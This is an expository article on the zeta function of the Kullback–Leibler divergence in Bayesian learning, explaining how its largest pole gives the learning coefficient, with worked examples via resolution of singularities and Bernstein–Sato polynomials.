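# Zeta functions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and how their poles set learning asymptotics

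## What is the zeta function of a learning model?

The zeta function of a learning model is a function of one complex variable z. Its value at z is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence raised to the power z, taken over the model's parameters and weighted by a prior distribution. The divergence measures how far the model at each parameter is from the distribution that generated the data. The zeta function becomes infinite at certain points, called poles, and the largest pole determines how quickly Bayesian learning improves as data accumulate. Sumio Watanabe brought this function into statistics around 1999 because the classical theory of learning fails for neural networks, mixture models and most other models with hidden structure.

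### The model and its divergence from the truth

Suppose that n data points X₁, …, Xₙ come independently from a probability density q(x), the true distribution. The statistician does not know q and proposes a model: a family of densities p(x|w), one for each parameter w = (w₁, …, w_d) in some region W of d-dimensional space. A prior density φ(w) on W gives each parameter a weight before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into the posterior density,

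p(w | X₁, …, Xₙ) = φ(w) p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(Xₙ|w) / Z,

where Z, the marginal likelihood, is the constant that makes the posterior integrate to one. To predict a new data point, a Bayesian averages p(x|w) over the posterior instead of picking a single w.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence at w is

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x|w) ) dx,

the average log ratio of the true density to the model density when the data come from the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when p(x|w) and q(x) are the same distribution. The parameters with K(w) = 0 form the optimal set W₀.

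If we ignore random fluctuations, the product p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(Xₙ|w) is roughly exp(−nK(w)) times a factor that does not depend on w. As n grows, the posterior therefore concentrates on parameters where K is very small, and its behavior there depends on the shape of K near W₀.

### Regular and singular models

The simplest case is a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean w, when the true mean is 0. Then K(w) = w²/2, a parabola, and the optimal set is the single point w = 0. With variance σ², K is the squared distance between the model's mean and the true mean, divided by 2σ². This formula also holds when the mean is a vector, and Graziani (2026) uses it for certain neural networks in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*.

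At an optimal parameter, the matrix of second derivatives of K is the Fisher information matrix. A model is regular when W₀ is a single point and this matrix is positive definite, so that K rises quadratically in every direction. The posterior of a regular model is close to a bell curve whose width shrinks like 1/√n. The standard formulas for regular models contain the constant d/2, where d is the number of parameters. For example, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common score for comparing models, includes a complexity penalty of (d/2) log n.

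Now let each data point be a pair (x, y). The input x comes from a fixed density r(x) on a bounded interval, and the model for y is a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean a·tanh(bx), where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. This is a neural network with one hidden unit, with input weight b and output weight a. If the true mean of y is 0 for every x, then

K(a, b) = (a²/2) ∫ tanh²(bx) r(x) dx.

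This vanishes when a = 0 or b = 0, so the optimal set is the pair of lines ab = 0, which cross at the origin. On either line, away from the crossing, K is flat along the line and the Fisher matrix has one zero eigenvalue. At the crossing the whole matrix is zero, because K behaves there like a constant times a²b². Since no quadratic function approximates K at that point, the posterior isn't approximately Gaussian.

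A model that is not regular is singular. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, separate two ways this can happen. Several parameters may be optimal, or the second-derivative matrix may be degenerate at an optimal parameter. The tanh model has both defects. A normal distribution with mean w² and true mean 0 has only the second, since K = w⁴/2 has a single zero and its second derivative vanishes there. If the true mean is instead tanh(x), the tanh model has only the first. Its only optimal parameters are then (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which differ by a sign flip that leaves the mean unchanged, and the Fisher matrix is positive definite at both. Duplicates of this kind cause little difficulty. The introductory essay *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* treats them as the easy part of the problem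 and attributes the real break with classical theory to the degenerate matrix.

So the same model can be regular for one true distribution and badly singular for another. Yamada and Watanabe (2018), in *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases*, therefore define "regular" and "singular" for the pair of model and true distribution. Watanabe notes in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* that the Fisher matrix of a three-layer network is degenerate exactly at the parameters whose output a network with fewer hidden units could reproduce. A network larger than the true distribution requires is thus in the singular case.

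The number of directions in which K curves can replace d if the remaining parameters have no effect. At the crossing point of the tanh model, however, that number is zero, which would suggest a model with no complexity, even though K is not identically zero near that point. The second derivatives therefore carry too little information to determine the model's complexity, but the zeta function carries enough.

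### Analytic functions and poles

A real function is analytic if, near each point of its domain, it equals its Taylor series at that point. Polynomials, exponentials and tanh are analytic. The function that equals exp(−1/w²) for w ≠ 0 and 0 at w = 0 is smooth but not analytic, because all its derivatives vanish at 0, so its Taylor series there is zero, while the function is positive at every other w.

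A function f(z) of a complex variable is holomorphic in a region if it has a derivative at every point there, meaning that (f(z+h) − f(z))/h approaches the same limit however h approaches 0 in the complex plane. This condition is strong enough that a holomorphic function equals its Taylor series near each point, and that two holomorphic functions that agree on a small disc agree on any connected region containing the disc where both are holomorphic.

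A function f has a pole of order m at z₀ if near z₀ it has the form

f(z) = g(z) / (z − z₀)^m,

where m is a positive whole number and g is holomorphic with g(z₀) ≠ 0. Thus 1/(z − 3)² has a pole of order 2 at z = 3. A function is meromorphic if it is holomorphic except at isolated poles. Any ratio of two polynomials is an example.

Because holomorphic functions are rigid, a formula can be extended beyond the region where it first makes sense. The series 1 + z + z² + … converges only for |z| < 1, where it equals 1/(1 − z). But 1/(1 − z) is meromorphic on the whole plane, with one pole at z = 1, and no other meromorphic function on the plane agrees with the series on the disc. This extension is called the analytic continuation of the series.

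### The definition

The zeta function of the model is

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

with the integral over W. For complex z, K^z means exp(z log K), and its absolute value is K raised to the real part of z, written Re z. Suppose Re z > 0 and W is compact, that is, closed and bounded. Then K has a largest value M on W, the integrand is at most M^(Re z) times φ, and since φ integrates to one, the absolute value of ζ(z) is at most M^(Re z). The integral therefore converges for every z with positive real part. Differentiating under the integral sign shows that ζ is holomorphic there.

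To the left of that half-plane, the integrand blows up on W₀, and whether the integral stays finite depends on how much prior weight lies where K is tiny. If K is small on a large part of the prior, the integral diverges for even a mildly negative power of K. If K rises steeply from a single point, the integral stays finite for more negative powers. The exponent at which convergence fails therefore measures how much prior weight the nearly optimal parameters carry.

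Hayashi (2021), in *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet*, gives the simplest worked case. Take K(w) = w² with a uniform prior on [0, 1]. Then

ζ(z) = ∫₀¹ w^(2z) dw = 1/(2z + 1).

The integral converges only for Re z > −1/2, but the expression on the right is meromorphic on the whole plane, with a single pole, of order 1, at z = −1/2. If we write the largest pole as −λ, then λ = 1/2, half the number of parameters. The factor ½ in K for the Gaussian mean does not affect the pole, since it only multiplies ζ by 2^(−z), which is never zero or infinite.

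With d unknown means, K is half the squared length of w. For a uniform prior on the unit ball, polar coordinates give ζ(z) = 2^(−z) · d/(2z + d), which has its pole at z = −d/2. So λ = d/2, as expected for a regular model.

Singular examples behave differently. For K = w⁴ on [0, 1] the integral is 1/(4z + 1) and λ = 1/4, so this one parameter counts for half as much as a regular one. For K = a²b² on the unit square the integral splits into a product,

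ζ(z) = ∫₀¹ a^(2z) da · ∫₀¹ b^(2z) db = 1/(2z + 1)²,

with a pole of order 2 at −1/2. In the tanh model K lies between two constant multiples of a²b², and a theorem of Yamada and Watanabe for models of this type gives the same pair of values: λ = 1/2 and order 2, where a regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1 and order 1. The numbers need not be halves or quarters. In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, Watanabe worked out the network with two hidden units, whose mean is a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), again with true mean 0. It has four parameters, and he found λ = 2/3 and order 1. The regular value would be 2.

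The poles of ζ are all real, negative and rational. Watanabe's main result is that if the largest pole is −λ and has order m, then λ and m together replace half the number of parameters, d/2, in the asymptotic formulas of Bayesian learning. The number λ is called the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. In particular, λ is the coefficient of log n in the free energy F, which is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood Z. When the prior is positive, λ is at most d/2, so by this measure a singular model is never more complex than a regular one with the same number of parameters.

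Watanabe (1999) proved the formula for the free energy and showed how to compute λ and m in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*. *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* outlined the theorem and its proof for the neural-network community, and *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* added the effect of different priors. *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (2001) is the long journal version. The integral predates its use in statistics, and Watanabe (2024) credits it to the mathematician Israel Gel'fand in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*.

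### The standing assumptions

The theory needs K to be analytic. If K were exp(−1/w²), the integral of K^z would be infinite for every negative z, so no positive λ could exist. In practice, authors put the condition on the log ratio log(q(x)/p(x|w)), which makes K analytic too. Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, requires this ratio to be analytic in w, with values in a space of functions of x whose fourth power, at least, has a finite average under the true distribution.

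The region W must be compact, which guarantees the bound M used above. Its boundary and the prior must also be reasonably well behaved. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines W by finitely many analytic inequalities and takes the prior to be a positive smooth function times a non-negative analytic one.

A prior that vanishes on W₀ changes the answer. Jeffreys' prior, a classical choice proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, does exactly this in singular models, because the determinant is zero there. Near the crossing point of the tanh model it behaves like |a||b|³. With K replaced by a²b², the zeta function on the unit square becomes a constant times

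1/(2z + 2) · 1/(2z + 4),

and λ climbs from 1/2 back to 1, the regular value. This agrees with the general theorem of Watanabe, by which λ is at least d/2 under Jeffreys' prior. The learning coefficient therefore belongs to K and φ jointly, and the usual convention is a prior that is positive on W₀, in which case only K matters.

Finally, the truth should lie in the model, so that W₀ is not empty. This is still a common assumption in current work, for instance in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). When the truth lies outside the model, the divergence never reaches zero, and one subtracts its minimum. With L(w) = −∫ q(x) log p(x|w) dx, the expected log loss, and w₀ a parameter that minimizes it, the definition becomes

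K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀),

and W₀ is the set of all minimizers. Watanabe adopts this form in his 2024 review, as does *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026). If the truth is in the model, the minimum divergence is zero and the two definitions coincide.

The subtraction keeps ζ and its poles intact, but the link from the poles to learning then needs an extra condition. Let f(x, w) = log( p(x|w₀)/p(x|w) ), whose average under q is K(w). The average of f² must be at most a constant times the average of f. This holds whenever the truth is in the model or the model is regular, but in general it fails otherwise, as *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) points out. For example, suppose the truth is midway between two different distributions in the model, so that both are optimal. At the second optimum, the average of f is zero but f is not identically zero, so the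 average of f² is positive and no constant satisfies the condition. The free energy then follows a different law.

### Conventions in the literature

Papers differ in the sign of the exponent, a factor of 2 and the letters they use. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, integrates K^(−z), so the poles are positive and λ is the smallest. He writes θ for its order. For the threshold of an ideal (the set of all combinations of some functions f₁, …, f_k, with analytic functions as coefficients), he integrates the square root of f₁² + … + f_k² to the power −z, and taking the square root doubles the smallest pole. The third column of the table gives the result under each convention for the same example, K = w² with a uniform prior on [0, 1].

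| Integral | Used by | Result for K = w² | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∫ K^z φ dw | Watanabe, Hayashi | 1/(2z + 1), pole at −1/2 | λ is minus the largest pole, m its order |
| ∫ K^(−z) φ dw | Lin, Graziani | 1/(1 − 2z), pole at 1/2 | λ is the smallest pole, m = θ |
| ∫ (f₁² + … + f_k²)^(−z/2) φ dw | Lin and Graziani, for ideals | 1/(1 − z), pole at 1 | λ is half the smallest pole, m = θ |

From here on, ζ(z) means the integral in the first row. The halving in the last row is valid when K lies between two positive constant multiples of the sum of squares.

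Watanabe's earliest papers use H for K, J for ζ and "stochastic complexity" for the free energy, and one integrates only over the parameters where K is below a small constant ε. The integral over the remaining parameters, where K ≥ ε, is finite for every z and so contributes no pole. Muta and Imaizumi leave out the prior and allow loss functions other than the log loss. Many authors call λ the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT, its name in algebraic geometry.

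## Why does the zeta function extend to the whole plane, and where are its poles?

The integral that defines ζ(z) converges when Re z > 0. In the examples so far, it had an explicit formula, such as 1/(2z + 1), that defines a meromorphic function on the whole plane. For a general K there is no such formula, and it isn't obvious that a meromorphic extension exists. Israel Gel'fand posed this as an open problem for powers of an arbitrary polynomial at the 1954 International Congress of Mathematicians. According to Veys (2024), in *Introduction to the monodromy conjecture*, he wanted an extension because it would help to show that linear differential equations with constant coefficients have fundamental solutions, which describe the response to a source at a single point.

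Joseph Bernstein and Sergei Gel'fand solved the problem in 1969, as did Michael Atiyah, independently, in 1970. Both proofs rely on resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964, ten years after the problem was posed. *Bernstein-Sato polynomials in commutative algebra* (2021) explains that resolution reduces the problem to monomials, which Israel Gel'fand and Georgiy Shilov had already dealt with. Bernstein later found another proof that uses differential operators instead of resolution.

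### Monomials

Take one parameter u between 0 and 1, let K(u) = u^(2k), and let the weight be u^h ψ(u), where ψ is smooth, k is a positive whole number and h is 0 or a positive whole number. The factor u^h may look arbitrary, but a change of variables will produce it later. The integral is

I(z) = ∫₀¹ u^(2kz+h) ψ(u) du.

A power of u has a finite integral near 0 only if its exponent is greater than −1, so I(z) converges for Re z > −(h + 1)/(2k). To get further left, split off the value of ψ at 0:

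I(z) = ψ(0)/(2kz + h + 1) + ∫₀¹ u^(2kz+h) (ψ(u) − ψ(0)) du.

The first term makes sense everywhere except at one pole. In the second, ψ(u) − ψ(0) is u times a smooth function. That extra power of u makes the integral converge for Re z > −(h + 2)/(2k), a strip further than before. Now do the same with N terms of the Taylor series of ψ. If cᵢ is the coefficient of uⁱ, then

I(z) = Σ cᵢ/(2kz + h + 1 + i) + a remainder,

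where i runs from 0 to N − 1 and the remainder is holomorphic for Re z > −(h + 1 + N)/(2k). Since N can be as large as we like, I(z) extends to the whole plane. Its poles can lie only at

z = −(h + 1 + i)/(2k), i = 0, 1, 2, …

Each has order 1 and residue cᵢ/(2k), so a candidate drops out if its Taylor coefficient is zero.

León-Cardenal (2021), in *Archimedean Zeta Functions and Oscillatory Integrals*, traces this method to Gel'fand and Shilov and suggests that the oldest example is Euler's gamma function, the integral of x^(s−1) e^(−x) over x > 0. The gamma function has a pole at each of 0, −1, −2, … because no Taylor coefficient of e^(−x) is zero.

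With d parameters, let K = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d) and let the weight be u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d) ψ(u). We can expand ψ in one variable after another, and the main terms are then constants times products of factors

1/(2k_j z + h_j + 1 + i_j),

one for each coordinate. A coordinate with k_j = 0 gives no pole, because z drops out of its factor. Every other coordinate has its own list of candidates, beginning at −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j). Where the lists of several coordinates meet, their factors multiply and the order of the pole can rise, but never above d.

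The function x²y² on the unit square, with constant weight, has k = 1 and h = 0 for both coordinates. Both lists begin at −1/2, and the integral is the 1/(2z + 1)² found earlier, so (λ, m) = (1/2, 2). For x²y⁴ the integral is

ζ(z) = ∫₀¹ x^(2z) dx · ∫₀¹ y^(4z) dy = 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)).

Here the x list begins at −1/2 and the y list at −1/4. The largest pole is −1/4 and comes from y alone, so (λ, m) = (1/4, 1). The flatter direction, y, determines λ, and x affects neither λ nor m.

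### What resolution of singularities provides

Most functions are not monomials, and some cannot be turned into one by an ordinary change of coordinates. For example, x² + y² is zero only at the origin, but a monomial in two variables that vanishes there also vanishes along a line through it. Hironaka's theorem makes K a monomial locally by using a change of variables that need not be one-to-one on the zeros of K.

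Let K be analytic near a point of W₀ and not identically zero there. The theorem supplies a d-dimensional manifold M, that is, a space that looks like ordinary d-dimensional space near each of its points, together with an analytic map ρ from M onto a neighborhood of the chosen point. The map has these properties:

- Away from the zeros of K, ρ is one-to-one and its inverse is analytic.
- ρ is proper: the points of M that it sends into a compact set form a compact set themselves.
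- Around each point of M where K(ρ(u)) = 0 there are coordinates u₁, …, u_d, with that point as their origin, in which

K(ρ(u)) = a(u) u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

|det ρ′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|,

where a and b are positive and the k_j and h_j are whole numbers, possibly 0.

Such a coordinate patch is called a chart. The Jacobian is the determinant of ρ′, the matrix of first derivatives, and its absolute value is the factor by which ρ scales small volumes. Where ρ maps a line of M to a single point, the Jacobian vanishes at a rate given by h_j.

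In general, Hironaka's theorem allows even or odd exponents in K(ρ(u)). Here the exponents are even because K is never negative, and an odd power of u_j would make K change sign as u_j passed through 0. Lin (2011), in *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics*, attributes this analytic version of the theorem to Atiyah and notes that Watanabe built his theory on it.

The theorem guarantees that ρ exists, and algorithms can find it, but they are slow. Lin reports that the available software typically took an extremely long time on his statistical examples and produced many charts unless he simplified the problem first. He was working with polynomials, and K is usually not a polynomial.

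### From charts to candidate poles

With ρ as a change of variables, the zeta function becomes

ζ(z) = ∫ K(ρ(u))^z φ(ρ(u)) |det ρ′(u)| du.

The zeros of K that ρ fails to treat one-to-one have volume zero and don't affect the integral. Because W is compact and ρ is proper, finitely many charts are enough. To avoid counting overlaps twice, choose smooth non-negative functions σ, one for each chart and zero outside it, that add up to 1 everywhere. Then cut each chart along its coordinate planes, so that every coordinate keeps one sign, and flip the negative ones. What remains is a finite sum of integrals of the form

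∫ u₁^(2k₁z+h₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d z+h_d) ψ(u) du,

with ψ = a^z · b · σ · φ(ρ(u)), plus a part from the region where K stays away from zero, which has no poles.

This is the monomial integral again. The only new feature is that ψ depends on z through a^z = exp(z log a). But a is positive, so log a is a smooth function and a^z is holomorphic in z on the whole plane. The Taylor coefficients of ψ then depend on z too, without adding any poles. So ζ extends to a meromorphic function on the whole plane, and its poles all lie among the numbers

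−(h_j + 1 + i)/(2k_j), i = 0, 1, 2, …,

where j runs over the coordinates with k_j > 0 in all the charts. Veys writes N_j for 2k_j and ν_j for h_j + 1, which turns the list into −(ν_j + i)/N_j.

Every candidate is a negative rational number. There are finitely many charts, so there is a largest candidate, and it belongs to i = 0. This suggests the formula

λ = min (h_j + 1)/(2k_j),

with the minimum over all coordinates in all charts, and with m equal to the largest number of coordinates that reach the minimum together in one chart. Zwiernik (2010), in *An Asymptotic Approximation of the Marginal Likelihood for General Markov Models*, uses it in this form to study tree-shaped models with hidden variables.

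In statistics, the boundary of the parameter region may cut through W₀, and the prior may vanish on W₀. Lin handles both by resolving the product of K with the analytic factor of the prior and the functions that define the boundary, which resolves all of them at once. The boundary then runs along coordinate planes, and the exponents of the prior add to the h_j. In the tanh model with Jeffreys' prior, K behaves like a²b² and the prior like |a||b|³, so the ratios are 2/2 and 4/2, and λ = 1 as before.

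### Why the largest candidate is always a pole

So far −λ is only a candidate pole, because when we add several integrals, a pole of one may cancel a pole of another. This happens, for example, if we resolve x²y⁴, even though it's already a monomial.

Cut the unit square along its diagonal. On the half where y < x, substitute y = xv with v between 0 and 1. The Jacobian is x, and K becomes x⁶v⁴. On the half where x < y, substitute x = yu, so that the Jacobian is y and K becomes u²y⁶. This pair of substitutions is a blow-up of the origin, the basic step in resolving singularities. It replaces the origin by the set of directions in which one can leave it, and v and u record the direction. The two halves contribute

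1/((6z + 2)(4z + 1)) and 1/((6z + 2)(2z + 1)).

Each fraction has a pole at z = −1/3 that ζ itself does not have. There, 4z + 1 = −1/3 and 2z + 1 = 1/3, so the two residues are equal and opposite, and the poles cancel in the sum. Adding the fractions gives the numerator (2z + 1) + (4z + 1) = 6z + 2, which cancels the common factor 6z + 2 in the denominator and leaves 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)).

The contribution of the first half can be negative, even though it continues the integral of a positive function, because −1/3 lies to the left of −1/4. The integral of v^(4z) diverges at z = −1/3, and its continuation 1/(4z + 1) is negative there. This can't happen at the largest candidate, because no such integral diverges there.

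To make the argument exact, take one of the monomial integrals in which m coordinates reach the minimum λ, and call the set of these coordinates J. Multiply the integral by (z + λ)^m and let z approach −λ. Each coordinate in J contributes 1/(2k_j), and the limit is

∏ 1/(2k_j) · ∫ ∏ u_j^(h_j − 2k_jλ) ψ(u) du.

The first product runs over the coordinates in J. The second product and the integral run over the others, with the coordinates in J set to 0 in ψ and z set to −λ. Since the other coordinates have (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) > λ, their exponents are greater than −1 and the integral converges in the ordinary sense. The function ψ is never negative, and it is positive at the origin of the chart if both the prior and σ are positive there. Lin chooses the functions σ so that this holds in every chart. The limit is therefore positive.

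Integrals with fewer than m coordinates at the minimum contribute 0 to this limit, because their poles at −λ have lower order. The coefficient of 1/(z + λ)^m in ζ is therefore a sum of zeros and at least one positive number, so it is positive. Thus ζ has a pole of order exactly m at −λ, and no pole to the right of it.

In *On Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, Saito (2007) requires the weight, here the prior, to be nonzero at some point where the smallest ratio occurs. If it vanishes at all such points, the largest pole may lie further left, as it does under Jeffreys' prior.

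It follows that λ is a positive rational number and that m is at most d. Different resolutions ρ can have different charts and exponents, but they all give the same λ and m because the integral that defines ζ does not involve ρ. For example, the blow-up of x²y⁴ added a ratio of 1/3 to the original 1/2 and 1/4, and the minimum stayed at 1/4. Saito defines the threshold without using a resolution. For a positive prior, λ is the smallest α for which K^(−α) has an infinite integral near W₀. *Meromorphic Continuation of Koba-Nielsen String Amplitudes* (2019), which applies the continuation theorem to integrals from string theory, also treats the independence as well known.

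### A sum of squares

For K = x² + y², one blow-up of the origin is enough. With x = u and y = uv,

K = u²(1 + v²),

and the Jacobian is |u|. The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so this is the required form, with 2k = 2 and h = 1 for u and k = 0 for v. The only ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The other chart, where x = uv and y = u, gives the same by symmetry, so (λ, m) = (1, 1).

This is the regular value d/2 for two parameters, which polar coordinates gave earlier. Without the Jacobian, the factor u² would give λ = 1/2. The Jacobian's exponent, h = 1, corrects for the fact that the whole line u = 0 in the chart represents a single point of the original plane.

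For a sum of d squares, the Jacobian of the blow-up is |u|^(d−1) and λ = d/2. Zwiernik mentions the case of three squares, where λ = 3/2. Saito proves more generally that if the lowest-degree part of K has degree p and vanishes only at the origin, one blow-up gives λ = d/p. For x⁴ + y⁴ this is 2/4 = 1/2, the same as for x²y², but x⁴ + y⁴ has multiplicity m = 1 while x²y² has m = 2.

### The cusp

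The curve y² = x³ has a sharp point, called a cusp, at the origin. Suppose a model consists of normal distributions with variance 1 and mean y² − x³, and the true mean is 0. Its optimal set is this curve, and K = ½(y² − x³)². We can drop the ½ because it doesn't affect the poles. Resolving the cusp takes three blow-ups. Lin's *Singular Learning Theory* (2011) plots exp(−NK) for K = (y² − x³)² beside the plots for x² + y² and x²y².

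Start with y = xy₁. Then

y² − x³ = x²(y₁² − x),

with Jacobian x (we can ignore signs). The zeros now consist of the line x = 0 and the parabola x = y₁², which touch at the origin without crossing. Coordinate lines cross at an angle, so this isn't yet a monomial.

Next put x = x₂y₁. The function becomes x₂²y₁³(y₁ − x₂), and the Jacobian of the two steps together is x₂y₁². The tangency has gone, but three lines, x₂ = 0, y₁ = 0 and y₁ = x₂, now meet at the origin. A monomial in two coordinates can vanish on only two lines through a point, so one more blow-up is necessary. Put x₂ = u and y₁ = uv. In terms of the original parameters, the three steps amount to

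x = u²v, y = u³v²,

and they give

K = u¹² v⁶ (v − 1)², with Jacobian u⁴v².

At u = v = 0 the factor (v − 1)² is not zero, and u and v serve as coordinates. Near u = 0, v = 1, the coordinates are u and v − 1. Either way K is a monomial times a positive factor. The remaining charts are also of this form, and across all of them K vanishes on four kinds of line or curve:

| Where K vanishes after resolution | 2k | h | (h + 1)/(2k) |
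|---|---|---|---|
| Line from the first blow-up | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Line from the second blow-up (v = 0) | 6 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Line from the third blow-up (u = 0) | 12 | 4 | 5/12 |
| The original curve y² = x³ (v = 1) | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The minimum is 5/12, and only one coordinate reaches it in any chart, so (λ, m) = (5/12, 1). At a smooth point of the curve, K is the square of one coordinate, whose ratio is 1/2. The cusp alone lowers λ for the whole model from 1/2 to 5/12.

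There is an independent check. Write x = r² cos θ and y = r³ sin θ, a variant of polar coordinates that covers the unit disc once as r runs from 0 to 1. The Jacobian is r⁴(2 + sin²θ), and K is r¹² times a function of θ. With weight 1 on the disc, the integral over r separates from the integral over θ:

ζ(z) = 1/(12z + 5) · ∫ |sin²θ − cos³θ|^(2z) (2 + sin²θ) dθ,

with θ going once around the circle. The function sin²θ − cos³θ has two zeros there, where the curve leaves the disc, and it changes sign at a steady rate at each. The integral over θ therefore converges for Re z > −1/2 and is positive at z = −5/12, and the largest pole of ζ is −5/12, of order 1.

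The same formula shows that many of the candidates can be spurious. The integral over θ can have poles only at −1/2, −3/2, −5/2 and so on, because the contributions at −1, −2, … from the two sides of each zero cancel. The table also gives the candidates −7/12, −2/3 and −3/4, among infinitely many others, but none of them is a pole for this weight.

Below the largest pole, this is the usual situation. León-Cardenal writes that the list of candidates is generally very big and that finding the true poles is hard. For complex plane curves, *Poles of the complex zeta function of a plane curve* (2018) notes that many of the curves introduced by blow-ups contribute no pole. *On Archimedean Zeta Functions and Newton Polyhedra* (2018) shortens the list for functions whose monomial exponents determine their resolution. The standard construction needs some auxiliary blow-ups to keep M smooth, and the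 article's list omits the candidates that these blow-ups produce.

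## How do Bernstein–Sato polynomials give the same continuation without resolving singularities?

We can also continue Euler's gamma function Γ(s), the integral of x^(s−1) e^(−x) over x > 0, without a Taylor series. Since the derivative of x^s is s·x^(s−1), integration by parts gives

s Γ(s) = Γ(s + 1).

The right-hand side is finite for Re s > −1. Dividing by s therefore extends Γ one unit to the left, with a pole at s = 0. Dividing by s + 1 as well extends it to Re s > −2, and so on.

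This argument needs only an operator, here d/dx, that lowers the exponent of x by one and leaves a polynomial in s as a factor. Israel Gel'fand's question, as Walther (2015) states it in *Survey on the D-module f^s*, concerns any real analytic function f of several variables, with f^s set to 0 wherever f is not positive. Mikio Sato found operators that lower the exponent of f, as d/dx does for x, for certain special polynomials f, and Joseph Bernstein found them for all polynomials.

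### The functional equation

Let f be a polynomial in x₁, …, x_d that is not constant. Then there are a differential operator P(s) and a nonzero polynomial b(s) with

P(s) f^(s+1) = b(s) f^s.

The operator P is a finite sum of terms, each of which takes partial derivatives and then multiplies by a polynomial in x and s. Many pairs P, b satisfy the equation. The Bernstein–Sato polynomial of f, or b-function, is the b(s) of lowest degree with leading coefficient 1. The customary letter s stands for the exponent z of the zeta function. Some authors start from f^s instead of f^(s+1), which moves every root up by one, as Kollár notes in *Singularities of Pairs*.

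Sato's special polynomials came from his theory of prehomogeneous vector spaces, where a group of linear maps can carry almost any point to almost any other. The determinant of an n×n matrix of variables is an example. If P is the same determinant with each variable replaced by the derivative with respect to that variable, then b(s) = (s + 1)(s + 2) ⋯ (s + n), an identity usually attributed to Arthur Cayley. General polynomials have no such symmetry. Budur, van der Veer and colleagues (2024), in *Bernstein-Sato ideals*, describe the existence of b as the birth of D-module theory, the algebraic study of systems of linear differential equations.

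Bernstein measures how fast such a system grows. Here the system consists of all expressions g·f^(s−k), where k is a whole number and g is a polynomial in x whose coefficients may be rational functions of s. Differentiating one of these expressions, or multiplying it by a coordinate, gives another. The expressions reachable from any one of them in up to N such steps span a space whose dimension is at most a constant times N^d. By Bernstein's inequality, no nonzero system of this kind can grow more slowly than N^d, so this one grows as slowly as possible. A system with minimal growth cannot contain an endless sequence of ever smaller subsystems.

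Each of f^s, f^(s+1), f^(s+2), … generates a subsystem that contains the next, so the subsystems stop shrinking at some f^(s+k). An operator Q then turns f^(s+k+1) back into f^(s+k). Replacing s + k with s and multiplying by the common denominator of Q's coefficients, a polynomial b(s), gives the functional equation. The argument does not use a resolution, but it gives little help in finding P.

### Continuing the zeta function

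Suppose first that K is a polynomial and that the prior φ is smooth and vanishes near the boundary of W. In general, the functional equation is an identity between formal symbols. Kollár points out that it becomes a true identity between functions if f is never negative, which is the case for K. Take Re z large enough for K^(z+1) to have all the derivatives that P needs. Then

b(z) ζ(z) = ∫ (P(z) K^(z+1)) φ dw = ∫ K^(z+1) φ₁ dw.

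The second equality follows from integration by parts. Moving each derivative from K^(z+1) to φ introduces a minus sign, and there are no boundary terms because φ vanishes near the boundary. The new weight φ₁ is also smooth and vanishes near the boundary. It depends polynomially on z and, unlike a prior, can take negative values.

The last integral converges for Re z > −1. Dividing by b(z) extends ζ to that half-plane, where its only possible poles are roots of b. Now treat the integral of K^(z+1) φ₁ in the same way, with z + 1 in place of z. After r rounds,

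ζ(z) = 1/( b(z) b(z+1) ⋯ b(z+r−1) ) · ∫ K^(z+r) φᵣ dw,

and the integral is holomorphic for Re z > −r. Since r can be as large as we like, ζ extends to the whole plane.

The denominator also restricts where the poles can be. Every pole is a root of b minus a non-negative whole number. The order of a pole z₀ is at most the sum of the multiplicities of the roots of b among z₀, z₀ + 1, z₀ + 2, …. Veys states the same bound using the gamma function. If b(s) is the product of factors s + μ, then ζ(z) divided by the product of the corresponding Γ(z + μ) has no poles.

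For K = x₁² + … + x_d² and the weight exp(−|x|²), one can see this in closed form. The weight does not vanish anywhere, but it decays fast enough for integration by parts to work, and the integral equals

π^(d/2) Γ(z + d/2) / Γ(d/2).

The poles are −d/2, −d/2 − 1, −d/2 − 2 and so on, all of order 1.

Two of the assumptions need attention in statistics. The first is that K is a polynomial, but a model's divergence is usually only analytic. Jan-Erik Björk extended the functional equation to analytic functions, as Takeuchi (2026) recounts in *The Legend of Masaki Kashiwara and Algebraic Analysis*, but the operator then exists only near a given point. Finitely many neighborhoods are enough, as with the charts of a resolution, and each has its own b. Multiplying K by a positive analytic factor, such as the ½ in many of the examples, does not change b.

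The second assumption, that the prior vanishes near the boundary, fails for a uniform prior on a box. If W₀ lies inside the box, we can separate off the part of the prior near W₀, and the rest contributes no poles. But if W₀ reaches the boundary, integration by parts leaves boundary integrals that may have poles of their own. Resolving K together with the functions that define the boundary, as Lin does, handles that case more directly.

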